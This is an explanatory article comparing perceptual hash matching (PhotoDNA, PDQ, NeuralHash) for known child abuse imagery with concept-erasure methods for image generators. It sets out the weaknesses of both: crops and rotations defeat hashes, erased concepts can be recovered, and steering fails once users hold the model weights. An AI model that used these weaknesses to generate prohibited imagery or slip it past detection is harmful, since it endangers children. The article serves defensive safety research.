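# What evasion of perceptual hash matching teaches about erasing concepts from generative models

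## Background: recognising known images and removing a model's abilities

Perceptual hash matching and concept erasure are two technical safeguards against prohibited images. Online platforms use hash matching to recognise copies of pictures that a child-protection body has already confirmed as illegal. They compute a short fingerprint of each upload, called a perceptual hash, and compare it with a list of the known pictures' hashes. Developers of image generators use concept erasure to alter a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, person, style or kind of content. Much of the work on both concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though companies also match hashes to enforce copyright, and researchers also erase the styles of particular artists.

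Hash matching is more than a decade older than concept erasure, and researchers have documented in some detail how it fails. Both safeguards set a boundary between prohibited and permitted content. We examine whether the ways people evade hash matching teach us anything about evading concept erasure.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. If the function is cryptographic, the smallest edit to the file changes the whole string. *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, a guide from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds and lists abuse imagery, gives the example of altering one pixel, which leaves the picture looking the same but makes its hash completely different. Cryptographers want this behaviour, known as the avalanche effect (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021). It makes a match very strong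 evidence that two files are identical, so exact matching rarely flags an innocent picture.

People often alter pictures when they share them, by adding a watermark or a line of text or by converting the file to another format. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of two hash functions from Facebook, cites such changes as the reason cryptographic hashes miss pictures that look the same to a viewer. A perceptual hash is designed instead to give similar pictures similar hashes. The matching system measures the distance between two hashes and treats the pictures as the same if that distance is within a limit, called the match threshold. According to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), such near-matching catches modified copies but adds some risk of flagging innocent images.

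Perceptual hashes also tolerate less change than the word "perceptual" suggests. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that the hash is computed from a lower-resolution version of the picture, in which minor edits mostly disappear. Matching still works well after format conversion, some loss of size or quality, or the addition or removal of small parts. But a hash cannot be used to recognise the same object in two photographs unless the photographs as a whole are very similar. It identifies a picture rather than its subject, so a second photograph of the same scene from another angle may well go unmatched.

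### Who keeps the lists and who checks them

Two of the main lists belong to the IWF and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected abuse from technology companies and the public in the United States. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 service providers. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives 3,224,085 hashes for the same date, with 54 member organisations subscribing to the list.

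A subscriber's software hashes each upload, checks the hash against the list and can block a match automatically, so the subscriber does not need the images themselves. Some safety companies prefer to use their own hash functions. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a secure environment where these companies can compute hashes from the IWF's images without storing or viewing them.

Matching is worth the effort because offenders circulate the same files for years. In 2025, service providers sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which only 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which only 28% were unique. Imagery of one child has appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. All of this is known material, meaning that analysts have confirmed and listed it. A hash check does not detect new material, because no list contains it, and an image generator can produce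 new material at every request. Concept erasure might help to fill this gap.

Whether a platform has to check uploads depends on where it operates. US law requires providers to report CSAM that they become aware of, but using NCMEC's list is voluntary. In the United Kingdom, codes under the Online Safety Act require services to use hash matching, and new rules from the regulator Ofcom extend the requirement to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The European Union's legal basis for voluntary scanning of private communications lapsed on 3 April 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. EU legislators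 have since restored the legal basis until 3 April 2028, but CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* notes that it now excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

That kind of encryption prevents a server from reading the content that passes through it. Client-side scanning instead checks the content on the user's device, before encryption or upload. In 2021, Apple announced such a system, which would use a hash function named NeuralHash to check photographs before they were uploaded to its iCloud storage service.

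### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Most of the research on concept erasure concerns text-to-image diffusion models. Such a model learns by repairing damaged pictures. During training, developers add random noise to an image, and a neural network estimates that noise from the damaged image and its caption. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the training objective for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, as the average value of

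‖n − Φ(zₜ, c)‖²

where n is the added noise, zₜ the noisy image at step t, c the caption in numerical form, and Φ the network's estimate. Training pushes this error down, and the network gets better at telling picture from noise.

Generation then runs the repair on an image that never existed:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers.
2. The program draws pure random noise, in a compressed representation that is much smaller than the final picture.
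3. The network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it. This repeats many times, and the prompt steers every round.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned-up representation into a full image.

The steering in the third step has a simple form. The network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

Φ(zₜ, ∅) + α · (Φ(zₜ, c) − Φ(zₜ, ∅)), with α greater than 1

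Here ∅ is the empty prompt, and a larger α makes the image follow the text prompt more closely. Erasure methods can modify the text encoder, the network or this steering.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write image generation as x = M(p, z), where the model M maps a prompt p and starting noise z to an image x. The ability to depict a subject lies somewhere in the numerical weights of M, so a developer can't prohibit that subject by adding or deleting a list entry. Kim and Qi therefore define the goal of erasure by its results. After a developer erases Van Gogh, a prompt that asks for his style should produce nothing that resembles it. This definition covers prompts that contain the erased concept, but not what the same weights might produce from other prompts.

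### Why a model can depict what it never saw

No training set contains every combination of things in the world, so a useful generator has to produce combinations that were not in its training data. The standard example is an avocado-shaped chair, which early models drew without having been shown one. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using circles and triangles that varied in colour and size. They withheld some combinations from training, and the models eventually produced them anyway.

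The ability appeared suddenly because it depends on several skills at once. To draw a small blue triangle, a model has to get size, colour and shape right, so its success rate is roughly the product of its success rates on each. If each is 50%, the model succeeds about 12% of the time, and if each is 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time, so steady progress on the separate skills looks like a jump in the combined ability. The same paper also shows combinations that fail for no obvious reason. Stable Diffusion readily recoloured a lizard, but when asked for pandas in unusual colours, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

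Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, have since measured the limits of this ability. They trained models from scratch on simple synthetic pictures, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. The variety of the pictures mattered more than their number. With four shapes and eight colours, models trained on 75% of the pairings got every remaining pairing right, and extra images of the same pairings brought no consistent gain. Going beyond the range of the training data was much harder. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Accuracy on unseen pairings of shape and number also remained poor, however many pairings the training set covered. The models were small and the pictures simple, but the results suggest that diffusion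 models recombine familiar features far more easily than they depict things outside their training data.

This is a problem for child protection because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, the US legal definition of CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each concept from separate images may be able to combine them. Removing every illegal image from the training data would not by itself remove that ability.

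### Access, errors and adversaries

How hard a safeguard is to defeat depends on what the attacker can see and change. An attacker with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access knows its inner workings. For image generators, the type of access largely depends on how the model is released. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers the model as a service, so users can choose a prompt and little else. Anyone can download an open-weight model, set the starting noise and change the weights themselves. Some companies do let customers adapt closed models through a paid service, as Creţu and colleagues note. The distinction matters a great deal in practice because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and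 the child-safety organisation Thorn.

Hash matching has a similar divide. A platform that matches on its servers can keep the hash function and the list secret. Client-side scanning puts code on a device the user controls, and Young and colleagues warn that a user might extract parts of the function or the list.

A matching system can wrongly flag a permitted image (a false positive) or miss a prohibited one (a false negative). Loosening the match threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. False negatives hurt victims, and The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the quality of companies' submissions, observed that false positives waste investigators' time. A service that checks a billion images will flag a thousand innocent ones even if it wrongly flags only one in a million. For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review potential matches.

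The terms "false negative" and "false positive" apply only by analogy to a model from which a concept has been erased, because the model doesn't flag anything. A false negative corresponds to recovery, in which someone gets the model to depict the erased concept again. A false positive corresponds to collateral damage, in which the model loses the ability to depict other, permitted things.

Error rates also depend on whether people are trying to evade the safeguard. A careless user reposts a file unchanged or with incidental edits, while a motivated adversary knows that a safeguard exists and works to get past it. Young and colleagues judge perceptual hashing excellent against everyday edits but vulnerable to deliberate ones. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* also called current designs widely vulnerable, yet reported no known real-world attack in over a decade of use. That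 record is reassuring only up to a point, because an image that evades a hash check leaves no match to count. It is consistent with a tool that catches many people who are not trying to hide. Generators probably face a larger share of motivated adversaries, because people who set out to make prohibited images are acting deliberately, and Kale and colleagues describe offenders who work together to get around safeguards.

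### Two lines around prohibited content

A hash list covers every picture whose hash is within the match threshold of a listed hash. Evasion means changing a picture so that its hash falls outside that range while people still see the same picture. For an erased model, the boundary is instead between inputs that produce the concept and inputs that don't, and recovery means finding an input, or a change to the weights, that brings the concept back. Creţu and colleagues stress that nobody can test every prompt with every starting noise, so a developer can observe that many attempts fail but cannot show that all of them would.

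Perceptual hash matching and concept erasure arguably share a lesson because both act on a measurable substitute for what people care about. Hash matching measures distances between strings, and erasure adjusts a model's response to a chosen set of prompts. An adversary can look for cases where the substitute doesn't match the real thing. However, an adversary evading a hash list only has to disguise a picture that already exists, whereas an erased concept might really be gone from the model, leaving nothing to disguise. Whether erasure ever achieves that is an empirical question.

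### Evidence from stand-ins

Researchers cannot test this directly, because the law bars them from holding or generating CSAM, even to check a safeguard, so they use lawful substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained models on separate photographs of blond people and of people in eyeglasses, taken from a public collection of celebrity faces. The models then produced blond people in eyeglasses, although the training data contained none. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses to stand in for the prohibited combination. Work on erasure in general relies on painters' styles and harmless objects.

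Tests with stand-ins are better evidence for hash matching than for concept erasure. A hash function processes pixel values and has no access to what makes a picture illegal, so a result on holiday photographs should hold reasonably well for other photographs. The experiments with shapes and colours show that a generator's abilities depend on what its training data contained and in how many combinations. Glasses appear on many kinds of people in many kinds of pictures. A success or failure with them is evidence about how models combine concepts, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the same result is for a combination whose parts are rarer or more closely tied to other concepts. Companies face the same limit when they test their own products. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing with stand-ins or avoiding such tests altogether.

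## How a perceptual hash decides that two pictures are the same

A perceptual hash function reduces a picture to a rough summary of its light and dark areas, and a matching system compares these summaries instead of the pictures. Designs differ in what they measure, but most share a sequence of steps that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

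The software first normalises the picture by shrinking it to a fixed size and often discarding the colour, so a large photograph and its thumbnail start out nearly alike. It then extracts coarse features, such as the average brightness of each region or how sharply the brightness changes across it, and turns them into a string of bits or numbers called the hash. Finally, it measures the distance between this hash and each listed hash, and reports a match if any distance is within the match threshold.

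For strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings differ. For strings of numbers, it is the Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

The early steps deliberately discard information, including details that distinguish similar pictures. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed the hash function PhotoDNA with Microsoft, described this on *Safeguarding Podcast* (Fairbrother, 2021) as a tension between two aims. A hash should survive small changes to a picture but also differ from the hash of every other picture.

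### A toy hash of sixteen bits

Rickard's *Perceptual Hashing* gives a simple method that shrinks the picture, removes the colour, then writes 1 for each cell lighter than the average and 0 for the others. Suppose a listed picture shows a pale sky above a dark hillside and shrinks to a 4 by 4 grid, with grey values on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A photo app then brightens a copy by adding 80 to every cell.

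| Row | Listed picture | Bits | Brightened copy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 210, 190, 180 | 1111 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | 1111 |
| 2 | 170, 120, 108, 160 | 1101 | 250, 200, 188, 240 | 1111 |
| 3 | 90, 60, 52, 80 | 0000 | 170, 140, 132, 160 | 0000 |
| 4 | 40, 30, 20, 50 | 0000 | 120, 110, 100, 130 | 0000 |
| Average | 110 | | 185 | |

Brightening adds 80 to every cell except the four lightest, which reach the limit of 255 first, so the average rises by only 75. The cell that started at 108, just below the old average, is now just above the new one. Its bit is the only one that changes, so the distance between the two hashes is 1. If every cell had risen by the same amount, the average would have risen with them and no bit would have changed.

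An unrelated picture, of a white cat in the middle of a dark sofa, is light only in the four central cells. Its hash is 0000 0110 0110 0000, which differs from the listed hash in 9 places. This is about what one would expect, since two random 16-bit strings differ in 8 places on average. So far, any threshold from 1 to 8 separates the copy from the unrelated picture.

Two more pictures make that impossible. A photograph of a white wall above a dark carpet has two light rows and two dark ones, so its hash is the same as the brightened copy's. Rotating the listed picture a quarter-turn clockwise changes its hash to 0011 0011 0001 0011, a distance of 8 from the original, although anyone would recognise it.

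| Picture | Distance from the listed hash | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened copy | 1 | Match |
| White wall, dark carpet | 1 | No match |
| Listed picture on its side | 8 | Match |
| Cat on a sofa | 9 | No match |

A threshold of 0 misses the brightened copy, while a threshold of 1 catches it but also flags the wall. Catching the turned picture requires a threshold of 8, and about 60% of all possible 16-bit hashes lie within that distance of the original's hash. No threshold gets all four pictures right, because the distances of true copies overlap with those of unrelated pictures. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) traces the trade-off between misses and false alarms to this kind of overlap.

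A longer hash records more of the layout, which reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, ran into this problem when they removed duplicates from what became a collection of 103.8 million images. The open-source perceptual hash they used, pHash, worked for copies that differed only in compression or size. But flipped and cropped copies could be as far from their originals as unrelated pictures were, so no threshold was reliable. For those copies, the team switched to a neural network trained to detect them.

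### What PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash measure

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft first deployed in 2009, measures changes in brightness. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but its *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) explains that the software converts a picture to black and white, divides it into squares and quantifies the shading. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs more of the algorithm from public information. In this reconstruction, the software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and computes four sums for each square. These sums record how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel leaves them unchanged unless some pixels reach pure white.

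Sources give the length of a PhotoDNA hash as either 144 values or 1,152 bits, and both are correct. The hash holds four sums for each of 36 squares, which makes 144 numbers. Each number lies between 0 and 255 and takes up 8 bits, for a total of 1,152 bits. Users usually compare two hashes by Euclidean distance, which can range from 0 to 3,060. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for deciding that two hashes match.

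Facebook released PDQ as open-source software in 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, credit pHash as an inspiration, though Facebook's engineers wrote PDQ from scratch. PDQ uses a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps a 16 by 16 table of pattern strengths and writes 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for the rest, which gives a 256-bit hash.

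Two unrelated PDQ hashes should differ in about 128 bits, and Facebook's engineers suggested treating two pictures as a confident match if their hashes differ in 30 bits or fewer. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, so a difference of 30 would be 12 standard deviations below the average and chance matches would almost never happen. But *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* found that some bits favoured one value in real pictures, particularly abuse images, and suggested that pictures of one genre tend to share features.

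That test is unusual because police officers, who can lawfully examine real abuse material, took part in it. It used 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations. After conversion to another file format, 99.96% of the images stayed within a distance of 30 from their originals. PDQ also worked well on images with added text and on all but the smallest thumbnails. It missed just over half of the images after the testers added a large opaque logo, and it did poorly on cropped and rotated pictures. PDQ's software can compute extra hashes for turned and mirrored versions, but using them effectively would have required a threshold of nearly 60, with more false matches and slower searches.

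Apple's NeuralHash uses features that a neural network learned during training, whereas engineers chose the features that PhotoDNA and PDQ measure. According to Rent Founder's *The problem with perceptual hashes*, the network reduces a picture to a list of decimal numbers, and a second step converts this list into bits. The hash is 96 bits long. Apple withdrew its 2021 scanning plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

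Even a 96-bit hash has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, far more than the number of pictures in the world. Length alone is a poor guide to how often false matches occur, because that depends on how evenly real pictures are spread over the possible hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that pictures of faces are spread very unevenly.

### The conditions of 2008 and the figure of one in 50 billion

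In 2008, Microsoft invited Farid to a meeting of about a dozen technology companies, which had spent five years without finding a way to remove abuse images from their services. Fairbrother lists four conditions that a solution had to meet at the time:

- It had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds.
- It could wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion.
- It had to classify at least 99% of images correctly.
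- It could not extract or share any identifiable image content.

Farid agreed with Fairbrother that these terms "were set up to fail". But he also thought they were meant for the wrong problem, that of recognising any abuse image, including ones nobody had seen before. At the meeting he learned how often the same confirmed images came back to NCMEC. He proposed the more modest goal of stopping copies of those images, which led to PhotoDNA.

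PhotoDNA came close to the required speed. In 2011, Farid said that computing one hash took four milliseconds, so a single computer could process 20 million images a day (The Dartmouth, *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool*, 2011). Ten years later, he told Fairbrother that it took about two milliseconds.

The condition on false matches is harder to assess. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told a committee of the US Congress that PhotoDNA had an expected error rate of about 1 in 50 billion, but did not explain the calculation. In 2023 the European Commission repeated the figure and described it as "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to Farid's testimony and found no method there. It matches the number in the conditions, so it may have started as a design target, though no published source settles the question.

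ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, puts the likelihood of a false match at 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach cites a claim by NCMEC of less than 1 in 1 trillion and suspects that it mixes test results with mathematical assumptions, which can be badly wrong. For example, a calculation that assumes PhotoDNA's values are spread evenly between 0 and 255 will tend to underestimate false matches, because real values are concentrated in part of that range. Evenly spread values would average 127.5, but Steinebach measured an average of about 64 across 160,000 photographs.

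Farid said in 2011 that Microsoft had scanned a billion images without a false positive. That is too few images to establish a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion. By a standard rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which here is about 1 in 330 million. Showing a rate of 1 in 50 billion would take about 150 billion images without an error.

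It is also unclear whether the figure is a rate per image or per comparison. The condition refers to images wrongly flagged, but Farid introduced the idea to Fairbrother by comparing two distinct pictures, which suggests a rate per comparison. The difference is very large because a system compares each upload with every hash on its list. With ten million listed hashes, a rate of 1 in 50 billion per comparison would mean roughly one false match in every 5,000 uploads.

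### How PhotoDNA performed in Steinebach's tests

Steinebach, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer SIT, tested PhotoDNA under ordinary conditions, not deliberate attacks. His first test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, a hard case because their poses are similar. He compressed, resized and cropped each photograph, then counted how many altered copies had hashes within various distances of the original's hash.

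| Threshold | Heavy compression: copies matched | Moderate crop: copies matched | Largest crop: copies matched | Photographs that matched a different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

Compression and resizing were hardly a problem, as expected for a function that shrinks every picture to 26 by 26 pixels. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA would satisfy the old 99% condition for these changes. Cropping is a bigger problem because it shifts the picture relative to the 36 squares, so each square covers slightly different content. The largest crop removed only a small part of the picture, but PhotoDNA still missed most of those copies at a threshold of 300, which was already loose enough for some photographs to match the wrong picture.

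A second test, on a more varied set of 40,000 photographs, showed the same pattern. After heavy compression, 59% of the copies were within a distance of 50 from their originals, but after a small crop, only 19 of the 40,000 were.

Steinebach also searched for chance matches among 160,000 photographs by comparing a random selection with all the others. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a correct match between a colour and a black-and-white version of the same picture. The next pair, at 221, came from a series taken within a short time, and lower-ranked pairs included photographs of the same giraffes with their heads in different positions. At a loose threshold, PhotoDNA therefore also matches different photographs of nearly the same scene. An investigator might welcome this, but it goes beyond recognising one particular picture.

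PhotoDNA had no built-in protection against mirroring or rotation, although Steinebach cites a Microsoft note from June 2023 about an update that handles both. He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, which allows a typical difference of about 12 to 15 points in each of the 144 values. But his tests involved at most 160,000 photographs. A service that checks billions of images against a much longer list may need a stricter threshold, which would miss more altered copies.

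## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Concept erasure methods differ in which part of the image generator they change and when. Kim and Qi sort them into three families. Fine-tuning trains part of the model further, in many small steps. Closed-form editing calculates new weights directly. Intervention at generation time leaves the weights unchanged and alters each run. Methods that switch off internal features or neurons don't all belong to one family, since some edit the weights and others are add-ons.

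Knowing how the denoising network takes in the prompt makes the families easier to tell apart. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, this network is a U-Net. The prompt enters through its cross-attention layers, while its other layers work on the picture itself. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of layer on two similar pictures of a car, made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the other layers contributed either way.

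### Fine-tuning: training against the concept's name

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no example pictures. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy. Written out in full, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the training minimises the average value of

‖Φ(zₜ, c) − [Φ₀(zₜ, ∅) − η · (Φ₀(zₜ, c) − Φ₀(zₜ, ∅))]‖²

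- Φ is the network in training and Φ₀ is the frozen original. Each estimates the noise in an unfinished picture.
- zₜ is the unfinished picture at step t, which the network in training has begun from the concept's name.
- c is the concept's name in numerical form, and ∅ is the empty prompt.
- η is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two estimates.

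The part in round brackets is what the concept's name adds to the original network's estimate. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference to pull a picture towards the prompt, whereas ESD subtracts one. Suppose that for one value in the picture, the original network estimates 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh". ESD's target is 0.3 when η is 1 and −0.1 when η is 3, both below the 0.5 that would teach the new network to ignore the name. ESD therefore trains the new network to shift its estimate in the opposite direction when given the name.

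The formula comes from a goal about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the new probability of an image x to be proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(x) is the image's probability under the original model and P(c | x) is the probability that the concept describes it. Take two images that were equally likely before, one that fits the concept with probability 0.9 and one that fits it with probability 0.01. With η at 1, the second becomes 90 times as likely as the first.

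The objective scores the response to one prompt, so it does not protect other concepts. It also compares only the network's estimates, which means a network can score well while its weights still hold everything needed to draw the concept.

Developers can choose which layers to train. Gandikota and colleagues recommend training the cross-attention layers to erase an artist's style, which a prompt usually has to name. To erase nudity, they train the other layers, because a prompt can produce it without mentioning it. They also wrote that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Later experiments disproved this by recovering erased concepts.

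ESD needs no existing images of a concept, so it seems attractive for material that developers are not allowed to possess. But the network starts generating images of the concept during training, so using ESD for CSAM might violate the legal ban on generating such images.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces concept ablation, which replaces the unwanted concept with a broader "anchor" concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, a famous cat, the method trains the network to respond to "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as it would to "a cute little cat". The first attempt trained the network to do badly on the unwanted concept, which also spoiled its pictures of related things. Even with an anchor, the training needs a second term to preserve the network's pictures of ordinary cats, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". Erasing a concept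 takes about five minutes.

### Closed-form editing: rewriting how the model reads a word

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training. Each cross-attention layer contains two tables of weights that translate the prompt. One produces "keys", which determine where in the picture a word applies, and the other produces "values", which determine what the word contributes there. Their method, UCE, replaces each original table W₀ with the table W that minimises

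Σ ‖W·cᵢ − W₀·c\*‖² + Σ ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, cᵢ, and is small when the new table translates each one as the old table translated a harmless substitute, c\*. For an artist's name the substitute might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second sum runs over a list of concepts to preserve, cⱼ, and is small when their translations stay the same. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best W directly, and the edit takes less than a minute. Unlike ESD, UCE has an explicit term for protecting other concepts, though this term covers only those the developer lists.

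The edit can also be made earlier, in the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) changes only the encoder's first block, but chooses the change by its effect on the last block, which represents the meaning of the whole prompt. Several image generators share the same encoder, so the edited version also works in FLUX, a newer open-weight model, without more training.

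### Steering each picture as it forms

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) leaves all the weights unchanged. Ordinary guidance uses two noise estimates, and this method adds a third, from a text that describes unwanted content. It subtracts a correction only where the prompt is pulling the picture towards that content. It can also skip the correction during the first few steps, so that the overall composition survives and only details change. ESD uses much the same arithmetic, but as a training target, so the effect ends up in the weights.

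Researchers still develop this approach, for example in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), but it slows down every request. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) timed three recent methods that act during generation and found that they added between 14% and 126% to the time per picture. More seriously, the steering is not part of the model. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note that it does not persist when users have white-box access, so it suits a closed-weight service better than an open-weight release.

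### Disabling neurons and features

One method, ConceptPrune, works roughly by finding the neurons that represent a concept and turning them off. Xiahou and colleagues object that a single neuron may respond to several concepts, so disabling it can damage permitted ones. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

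The SAeUron method attaches such an autoencoder to the generator and suppresses the unwanted features each time it generates an image. Xiahou and colleagues use theirs only for fine-tuning. They calculate what one block of the network would output without the concept's features, then fine-tune that block to produce this output, so the finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

Kumar and colleagues build the filter into the model. In modern generators, text signals pass through a narrow layer before reaching the part that makes the image. The team replaces that layer with a trained substitute whose features a developer can disable individually, and keeps the original weights in the rest of the image-making network. They say the filter persists under white-box access because the model needs the substitute to work.

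### Avoidance and removal

Any of these methods can stop a model from drawing Van Gogh when asked, but the model may still be able to do it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure might work. It may steer the model away from a concept the model can still depict (avoidance), or it may destroy the model's ability to depict the concept (removal).

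Under avoidance, the model can still draw Van Gogh's style, but the prompts that name it no longer lead there, though other prompts might. Under removal, those prompts still aim at the style, but the model can no longer draw it and produces the closest thing it still can. In terms of probability, avoidance makes the concept unlikely for certain prompts, while complete removal would make it unlikely for every input.

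The location of an edit sometimes shows whether a method removes a concept or makes the model avoid it. Safe Latent Diffusion changes no weights, so it cannot have removed anything. Edits to the text encoder or to the layers that process the prompt leave most or all of the image-generating parts of the model unchanged, so they probably cause avoidance. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise describes many existing methods as redirecting text about the target towards other concepts.

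Two other methods in Lu and colleagues' tests come closer to removal. Gradient ascent trains the network to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the concept, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction from the copy's changes. Both affected unrelated concepts more than ESD or UCE did. Methods like the version of ESD that trains the picture-making layers are the hardest to classify from their design. That version of ESD could in principle destroy the concept, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it behaved like an avoidance method.

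### When the model draws something else

A diffusion model turns noise into a picture whatever the prompt, so it usually produces a coherent image even for a string of random letters. It has no way to signal that a word is unfamiliar. If a developer erases "dog", asks for a picture of a dog and gets a landscape, that result doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept.

One would therefore expect a landscape whether the model had lost the ability to draw dogs or only the connection between that ability and the word "dog". ESD and concept ablation directly train the model to respond differently to the concept's name, so a different picture shows little more than that the training worked.

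| What a tester observes | If the model avoids the concept | If the concept is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a prompt that names it | A plausible other picture | A plausible other picture |
| Replacements over many attempts | Usually varied | Usually similar to one another |
| Pictures from other kinds of input | The concept may reappear | The concept should not reappear |

Lu and colleagues' measurements support this. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each with ordinary prompts for the erased concepts. For every method, a classifier recognised the concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures. Gradient ascent scored 0.6% and one version of ESD scored 1.0%, although the team assigns them to opposite categories. The methods differed widely only in the recovery tests, which used other kinds of input.

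The images that replace an erased concept are weaker evidence of whether a method removed the concept or avoids it. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of the erasure, gradient ascent and the task-vector method often settled on one consistent substitute, as would be expected if the concept had been removed. ESD's substitutes varied more and resembled what the model draws with no prompt. But the team acknowledges that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, as concept ablation is designed to do. They call the division between removal and avoidance "not absolute", since some methods looked like removal in one test and avoidance in another. Their study covered only ten objects and three art styles.

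Of the two, only avoidance leaves an adversary something to find, so only avoidance has a counterpart in hash matching.

### How researchers score erasure

The standard tests measure whether the concept still appears and whether the model still works for everything else. To check for the concept, researchers generate many pictures from prompts that name it and count how many a classifier recognises as showing it. Gandikota and colleagues did this for ten kinds of object, with 500 pictures of each. On average, the classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of pictures before erasure with ESD and 12.6% afterwards. The rate for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building. The rate for cassette players fell to 0.6%, but it was only 15.6% before erasure, so a low score means little without the original model's score.

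The usual test for nudity uses 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users. Many of the prompts do not mention nudity. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, and in 134 after ESD. Gandikota and colleagues also tested the erasure of styles by asking 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from a particular artist. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, genuine works by similar artists averaged 3.16, and imitations made after ESD averaged 1.12.

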